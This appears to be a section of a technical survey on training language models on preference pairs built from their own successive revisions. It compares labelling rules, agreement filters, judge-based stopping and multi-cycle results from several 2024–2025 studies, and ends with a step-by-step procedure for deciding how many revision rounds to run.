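Zeng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer each prompt and then revise its answer three times. Each time, they gave the model the prompt and its latest answer, and it could either improve that answer or replace it with a new one. They used 5,000 prompts in the first retraining cycle and 10,000 new ones in the second.

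The model first had to be trained to revise its answers. After ordinary fine-tuning, three revisions lowered its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 15.9% to 13.8%. When the fine-tuning also included examples of turning a worse answer into a better one, three revisions raised the win rate from the same 15.9% to 20.0%. Zeng and colleagues then trained the model on 30,000 existing preference pairs before collecting any pairs from the model itself.

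Two methods were tried for building pairs from the four answers to each prompt. The position rule rejected the first answer and chose the third revision. The other method scored all four answers with a reward model, then chose the highest-scoring answer and rejected the lowest-scoring one. The table gives length-corrected win rates for AlpacaEval 2.0, win rates for Arena-Hard (a set of 500 technical questions) and accuracy for MATH.

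| Training on self-generated pairs | AlpacaEval 2.0, first answer | AlpacaEval 2.0, third revision | Arena-Hard, first answer | Arena-Hard, third revision | MATH, first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 19.1% | 28.8% | 17.4% | 23.5% | 38.3% |
| position rule, cycle 1 | 23.9% | 37.4% | 22.0% | 31.1% | 39.9% |
| position rule, cycle 2 | 28.4% | 41.3% | 24.9% | 32.0% | 39.5% |
| reward model, cycle 1 | 32.7% | 50.2% | 31.9% | 37.5% | 46.1% |
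| reward model, cycle 2 | 45.0% | 62.3% | 38.0% | 50.3% | 48.7% |

The reward model led to much better results, but not necessarily because its labels were more accurate. It also changed which answers went into the pairs, since the best and worst of four answers are often not the last and the first. Zeng and colleagues kept the model closer to its reference when training on pairs from the position rule, because they expected those pairs to be noisier. DPO had a weight of only 0.2 in their loss, and the rest went to a term that trains the model to revise.

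They think the position rule's noise had begun to do harm by the second cycle. On held-out prompts, the benefit of revising shrank from the first cycle to the second under the position rule but grew with the reward model. On Arena-Hard, the benefit under the position rule also fell, from 9.1 to 7.1 points. The reward-model version gained more from revising after its second cycle despite starting from better answers, which is evidence against the explanation that better first answers left less to improve. Despite any harm from the noise, the position-rule model's AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores still rose in the second cycle.

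Before the first cycle, three revisions raised accuracy on MATH from 38.3% to 42.4%, so the position rule would have given only about four more correct labels than backwards ones per 100 problems. This may partly explain why the position-rule model gained so little on mathematics.

Successive revisions seemed to give better data than separate attempts. When Zeng and colleagues used the reward model to choose among independent answers instead, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 after two cycles was 40.7%, compared with 45.0% for revisions. But they didn't compare three revisions with one or two, so their results don't show that three is a good number.

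### Keeping a question only if the revisions agree

Ding and Zhang combine three revisions with an agreement filter, as described earlier, and use the last revision as the chosen answer. Their model averaged 63.2 on eight benchmarks of questions about pictures before training on its own pairs, 63.9 after one cycle and 64.1 after two.

It isn't clear how many pairs these gains required. Ding and Zhang write that they sample 5,000 questions per cycle and then apply the filter, but their algorithm keeps sampling until it has accepted 5,000 pairs. If two-thirds of questions pass the filter, the first procedure gives about 3,300 pairs per cycle and the second needs about 7,500 questions. Their appendix mentions 10,000 unlabelled questions in total, which fits the first procedure.

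They also make the rejected answer worse on purpose. They cut the model's first answer at a random point, keep the opening, and have the model write the rest from a copy of the picture with visual noise added. This helps because three rounds of revision alone raised the average score of the model that produced the first set of pairs by only 1.2 points. If the training questions behaved like the benchmarks, the position rule would have given only about 60 more correct labels than incorrect ones from 5,000 questions. Degrading the rejected answer can turn a tie between two right answers into a correctly labeled pair with a clear difference, but it can't help when the chosen answer is wrong.

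Ding and Zhang didn't test their method without the filter, and training with the DPO part of their loss alone brought minimal improvement. The gains of 0.7 and 0.2 points therefore provide little evidence about the filter itself.

In the earlier worked example, each round fixes 30% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones. All three revisions are right for 437 of the 1,000 questions, and all three are wrong for 225. The filter would keep all 437, since right answers always agree, but it would keep one of the 225 only if all three revisions repeat the same mistake.

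| | No filter | Filter, persistent errors always repeat | Filter, half of them repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions kept | 1,000 | 663 | 550 |
| Accuracy of the last answer | 67% | 66% | 80% |
| Decisive pairs, first answer against last | 431 | 165 | 156 |
| Label accuracy | 82% | 88% | 94% |
| Effective number of pairs | 175 | 96 | 119 |

The filter makes the chosen answers more accurate only if wrong answers differ from one another. If persistent errors always produce the same wrong answer, it discards almost the same proportion of right answers as wrong ones. Successive revisions are likely to repeat an error, and two wrong answers to a yes/no question are always the same.

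Label accuracy among the decisive pairs improves even when every error repeats. To pass the filter, an answer that the model fixed in the first round has to stay right for two more rounds, which happens 81% of the time. An answer that it spoiled has to stay wrong, which happens only 49% of the time. In the notation of the two-state model, with $s$ as the share of persistent errors that repeat, the label accuracy after filtering is

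$$\frac{(1-a_0)\,c\,(1-d)^2}{(1-a_0)\,c\,(1-d)^2 + a_0\,d\,s\,(1-c)^2}.$$

This is higher than without the filter whenever $(1-d)^2$ is greater than $s(1-c)^2$. If all errors repeat, the filter helps only if the model fixes wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoils right ones. On ScienceQA, InternLM-XComposer-2-7B fixed about 10% of its wrong answers and spoiled about 23% of its right ones. If those rates held for three rounds and all errors repeated, the filter would lower the label accuracy from 11% to 8%. If the model instead chose at random among three wrong options each time, the filter would raise it to 45%.

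In the worked example, the filter also removes more than 60% of the decisive pairs, which lowers the effective number from 175 to 96 or 119. A single unfiltered round would give 89. The developer would therefore run three rounds and get little more than one unfiltered round provides, although the cleaner labels would allow a higher cap on the DPO margin.

Four examples in Ding and Zhang's appendix show how the filter can reject good pairs. In each, the model's first answer is wrong and its last is right. In two, it finds the right answer at the first revision and keeps it, so the pair would pass. In the third, about whether a pizza is cut in half, it corrects itself only at the second revision. In the fourth, about the colour of some text, it answers "grey" three times before answering "white". The filter would reject the last two, even though the position rule would have labelled them correctly.

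### Revising until a judge stops preferring the new answer

*Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) lets the number of rounds vary from question to question. A model criticises an answer, rewrites it, and then compares the two versions for accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and relevance. If the new version wins, the model refines it again, for up to ten rounds in total. Otherwise the process stops and keeps the earlier version.

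In one test the process took 3.4 rounds on average. On TULU, a set of 78,000 instructions and answers, most questions got only one or two refinements. Running three rounds every time would often have meant continuing after the judge no longer detected any improvement.

The judge mattered more as the number of rounds increased. When GPT-4 compared results produced with and without a judge, it didn't clearly favor either after one or two rounds, but with more rounds it picked the judged version up to 72.5% of the time. Without a judge, the answer after nine rounds beat the answer after six only 40% of the time, partly because the answers kept getting longer.

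Cayir and colleagues also tested the process on deliberately bad starting answers, including wrong acronyms, padded replies and common misconceptions. They report an 85% improvement in accuracy on the acronyms, a 52% reduction in the length of the padded replies, and a 92% improvement in truthfulness on the misconceptions, as scored by GPT-4. These tests show that the process can repair poor drafts, but not what happens when the judge's verdict is wrong, since judging is easiest when the first answer is obviously bad.

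In another test, Cayir and colleagues examined the judge directly by repeating each comparison ten times with the answers in random order. The judge always preferred the first refinement to the original answer, but its agreement with its earlier verdicts fell to 80% within the first four refinements. Agreement was close to 50% when it compared the last accepted answer with the one it had rejected. The decision to stop was therefore nearly random, so a developer shouldn't turn that final comparison into a preference pair.

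Suppose a judge is added to the position rule, and that it picks the right answer in 80% of decisive pairs and its mistakes are unrelated to those the model makes when revising. The first round of the worked example gives 180 fixed answers and 40 spoiled ones. The judge accepts 144 of the fixed answers and 8 of the spoiled ones, so label accuracy rises from 82% to 95% and the effective number of pairs from 89 to about 122. Using the judge alone to label all 220 pairs would give an accuracy of only 80%. The gain comes from keeping a pair only when the position rule and the judge agree, and it shrinks if the same model revises and judges, since it may approve its own mistakes.

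Stopping early also misses some corrections. In the same example, 420 questions have a wrong answer both before and after the first round. If the judge rejects half of those revisions, 210 questions get no further attempt, although the next round would have fixed 63 of them.

Cayir and colleagues used the final answers for supervised fine-tuning, not DPO. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 37.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 after training on the refined answers and 34.8% after training on the original ones. It is unclear from these scores how preference pairs from the same process would perform, or whether using the judge's stopping rule leads to a better model than running a fixed number of rounds.

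A separate model can decide more reliably when to stop. Ding and Zhang tested their trained model on MathVista, a set of math questions about pictures. Revising every answer three times gave 54.0% accuracy and took 13.2 GPU-hours. When a verifier instead checked each answer, passed its criticism to the model if the answer seemed wrong, and stopped the revisions once the answer seemed right, accuracy rose to 55.9% and the time fell to 8.7 GPU-hours. Ding and Zhang used this rule only for answering questions, but a developer could also use it to collect preference pairs.

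### How errors carry over between cycles

In a retraining cycle, the model learns from its labels and then helps produce the next set. A mistake it has learned to favour will appear in more of its answers, get more votes, and look more plausible to a judge based on the same model.

Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer in 45% of its attempts at a question. If the developer samples eight attempts and requires at least four to agree, that answer reaches the threshold 52% of the time. If training on the resulting pair raises the rate to 60%, the answer reaches the threshold 83% of the time in the next cycle, so the same filter is much less likely to stop it.

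Raising the threshold to six votes would lower the chance to 32%. This is a good reason to tighten a vote filter as the model becomes more consistent, and Prasad and colleagues used stricter thresholds in later cycles. But a right answer that the model gives 60% of the time would also pass only 32% of the time, because the filter depends on how often the model gives an answer, not on whether the answer is correct.

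The reference model adds to the effect. In DPO, wrong labels cap how far the model can move from its reference, but many developers use the latest model as the new reference in each cycle. The cap then applies again from the new position. If the flip rate $\varepsilon$ stays the same for $K$ cycles, the largest total change in the ratio between the better answer's probability and the worse one's is

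$$\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^{K/\beta}.$$

With a flip rate of 20% and a $\beta$ of 0.5, one cycle allows a 16-fold change and two allow a 256-fold change. This helps when most labels are right. On the earlier questions about successive percentages, where 90% of the labels were backwards, the same setting allows an 81-fold change towards the wrong answer in one cycle and a 6,561-fold change in two.

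By then the model may never give the right answer. Its attempts at those questions all agree, so they produce no decisive pairs, and the measured flip rate for the whole dataset may even fall. Only outside labels, such as known answers, would reveal the problem. Starting each cycle from the original model, as Ye and colleagues did, avoids this compounding.

### Results over several cycles

In *Self-Evolutionary Large Language Models Through Uncertainty-Enhanced Preference Optimization*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that noisy labels hold back repeated training and that the problem worsens with each cycle. They add a third model, an "estimator", to the usual language model and reward model. The estimator predicts whether the answers in a pair are in the right order. It makes ten predictions for each pair while randomly switching off parts of its network, and a pair is less likely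 to enter the training set if its predictions vary a lot.

If $p_t$ is the estimated probability in run $t$, $\bar p$ the average over $T$ runs, and $H$ the entropy, which measures how undecided a prediction is, the uncertainty is

$$B = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t).$$

If half of the runs give 0.9 and the other half 0.1, $B$ is about 0.37. If every run gives 0.9, $B$ is zero, which is appropriate when the label is right. But $B$ is also zero if every run gives 0.5, so a pair counts as certain even when no run favors either response. $B$ also misses mistakes that the estimator makes in every run, and the estimator starts from the language model's own weights.

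(The method also smooths the labels of uncertain pairs. Taken literally, the published formula would put almost all the weight on the reversed label in any large dataset, because it depends on sampling probabilities that sum to one over all the pairs. The implementation presumably differs, since the model improved.)

Wang and colleagues checked samples of 200 pairs and found that choosing pairs by uncertainty lowered the noise rate by more than 20% compared with random selection, but by a little over 3% compared with taking the pair with the largest reward gap.

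With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate against its fine-tuned starting version was 69.94% after one cycle, 71.53% after two and 70.21% after three. The drop in the third cycle is about 11 of 805 questions and could be chance. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics stayed between 88.8% and 88.9% throughout. Training once on the pairs from all the cycles gave a win rate of 70.39%, about the same as after the third cycle, but the model trained in three separate cycles did a point better in a comparison with GPT-4.

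The estimator seemed to matter more than the number of cycles. Without it, accuracy on grade-school mathematics was 87.1%, compared with 88.9% for the full method. The fine-tuned model scored 88.2%, so training on unfiltered pairs appears to have made it worse. Wang and colleagues say these figures come from the first cycle, but the 88.9% matches their second-cycle result, so the versions with and without the estimator may have had different amounts of training.

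Chen, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *TSO*, compared two sources of pairs over three cycles with a 66-billion-parameter model. One version paired the best and worst of the model's own answers, as chosen by another model. That version's score on AlignBench, a test of Chinese-language answers, rose from 6.08 to 6.22, fell to 6.12 and recovered to 6.21. The paper's own method reached 6.96. The researchers conclude that a model's own answers carry its flaws into later cycles.

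The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of errors building up. Half of the more successful method's data paired chosen answers from people and a 175-billion-parameter model with rejected answers from older or smaller models. Better chosen answers could explain much of the lead even if errors didn't build up. An outside model also scored the answers in the weaker version, so that version's results don't show what happens when a model labels its own work.

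In another experiment, Chen and colleagues varied which model supplied the rejected answers, while the chosen answers always came from people or the largest model. The score on their own test was 3.90 when the rejected answers came from the model in training, and between 4.05 and 4.12 when they came from any of seven other models. The researchers suggest that a model does badly when it has to learn to reject all of its own answers. The position rule also rejects every first draft, but it chooses another answer by the same model, so the effect may be weaker there.

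Fixed labels can also become less accurate as a model improves. Yang, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization*, studied self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), an earlier method that always labels the human-written answer as better than the model's own. In each cycle, GPT-4o-mini rated about 30% of the model's answers as equal to or better than the human ones. That figure includes ties, so the model's answer must have won a smaller share of the pairs that had a clear winner.

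The rating itself is debatable. One prompt asked for a review of a recently bought piece of clothing. The human writer declined, saying they couldn't buy clothes, while the model described a blouse it had never bought. Yang, Le and colleagues present the model's answer as the better one. It follows the instruction more closely, but a developer who wants a truthful assistant might keep the original label.

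Their method uses GPT-4o-mini to pick the better answer instead of always choosing the human one. It also adds noise to the reference model's output during training. Despite the method's name, this noise is unrelated to wrong labels. It is meant to keep the model changing, because with SPIN the model's answers hardly differed from one cycle to the next. The added noise helped most in the first cycle after the warm-up, and the new labels helped most in the second. Wrong labels were therefore only part of the reason SPIN stopped improving.

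| Method | Measure | Start | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and Zhang | average of eight picture benchmarks | 63.2 | 63.9 | 64.1 | not run |
| Wang and colleagues | win rate against the fine-tuned model | 66.4% | 69.9% | 71.5% | 70.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, model's own answers | AlignBench | 6.08 | 6.22 | 6.12 | 6.21 |
| Chen and colleagues, mixed sources | AlignBench | 6.08 | 6.43 | 6.74 | 6.96 |
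| SPIN, 3-billion-parameter Llama | average of six benchmarks | 51.6% | 51.9% | 51.8% | 51.7% |
| Yang, Le and colleagues, same model | average of six benchmarks | 51.6% | 52.3% | 52.5% | 52.8% |

The two methods that were still improving in the third cycle both used outside information, either answers from people and a larger model or judgements by GPT-4o-mini. The others made most of their gains in the first one or two cycles. Prasad and colleagues, who relied on votes, likewise found only a small gain from a third cycle. None of the methods that levelled off collapsed within three cycles, so over so short a period an extra cycle is more likely to waste computation than to cause collapse. These results are averages, though, and could hide mistakes that became more firmly established on particular topics.

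### A procedure for deciding when to stop

None of these six studies varies only the number of correction rounds and reports yield, label accuracy and the trained model's performance together. Such an experiment would use the same questions, starting model and loss, and build separate training sets after one, two, three and four rounds. It would also need sets of equal size to separate the effect of cleaner labels from the effect of more pairs. Until someone runs it, developers have to measure the trade-off on their own model and task.

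A developer can measure whether the computation for another round would be better used on new questions. In the worked example, pairing the first answer with the last gives an effective number of about 45 for every 1,000 answers the model writes, including drafts, with one round, 48 with two, 44 with three and 39 with four. If new questions are free, two rounds are the most efficient, but only slightly. If questions are scarce, it is worth running more rounds. The best number of rounds would differ for a model that fixes and spoils answers at other rates.

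The following procedure puts these considerations together for tasks with checkable answers.

1. Set aside three groups of questions with known answers: one for checking labels, one for comparing trained models and one for a final test. Keep all of them out of the training data. The label-checking group should resemble the training questions in subject and difficulty.
2. Have the model revise its answers to the label-checking group for more rounds than seem necessary, perhaps four. Record every answer.
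3. For each round, count the correct labels, backwards labels and ties, both for successive answers and for the first answer against the latest. Calculate the yield and the flip rate. In the worked example, about 450 questions would give 100 decisive pairs in the first round. A model that changes very few answers would need many more.
4. Apply any filter or judge to the same questions and count again. Look at separate topics where there are enough pairs.
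5. Rule out rounds where about half or more of the new labels are backwards, unless a filter or judge can repair them. From the remaining options, train small models on pairs from different numbers of rounds and compare them on the second group of questions. The effective number of pairs can narrow the choice beforehand.
6. Before starting another retraining cycle, repeat the label check with the updated model. Its rates of fixing and spoiling answers will have changed, and so may the threshold that a vote filter needs.
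7. Stop when a new cycle no longer improves performance on the second group by more than repeated training runs differ from one another. Keep the best earlier model and use the final test only once, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate how good a model is.

For open-ended tasks, people can compare a sample of pairs from each round without knowing which answer came first. Their choices give a rough flip rate, and the pairs they can't decide on show roughly how many are ties.
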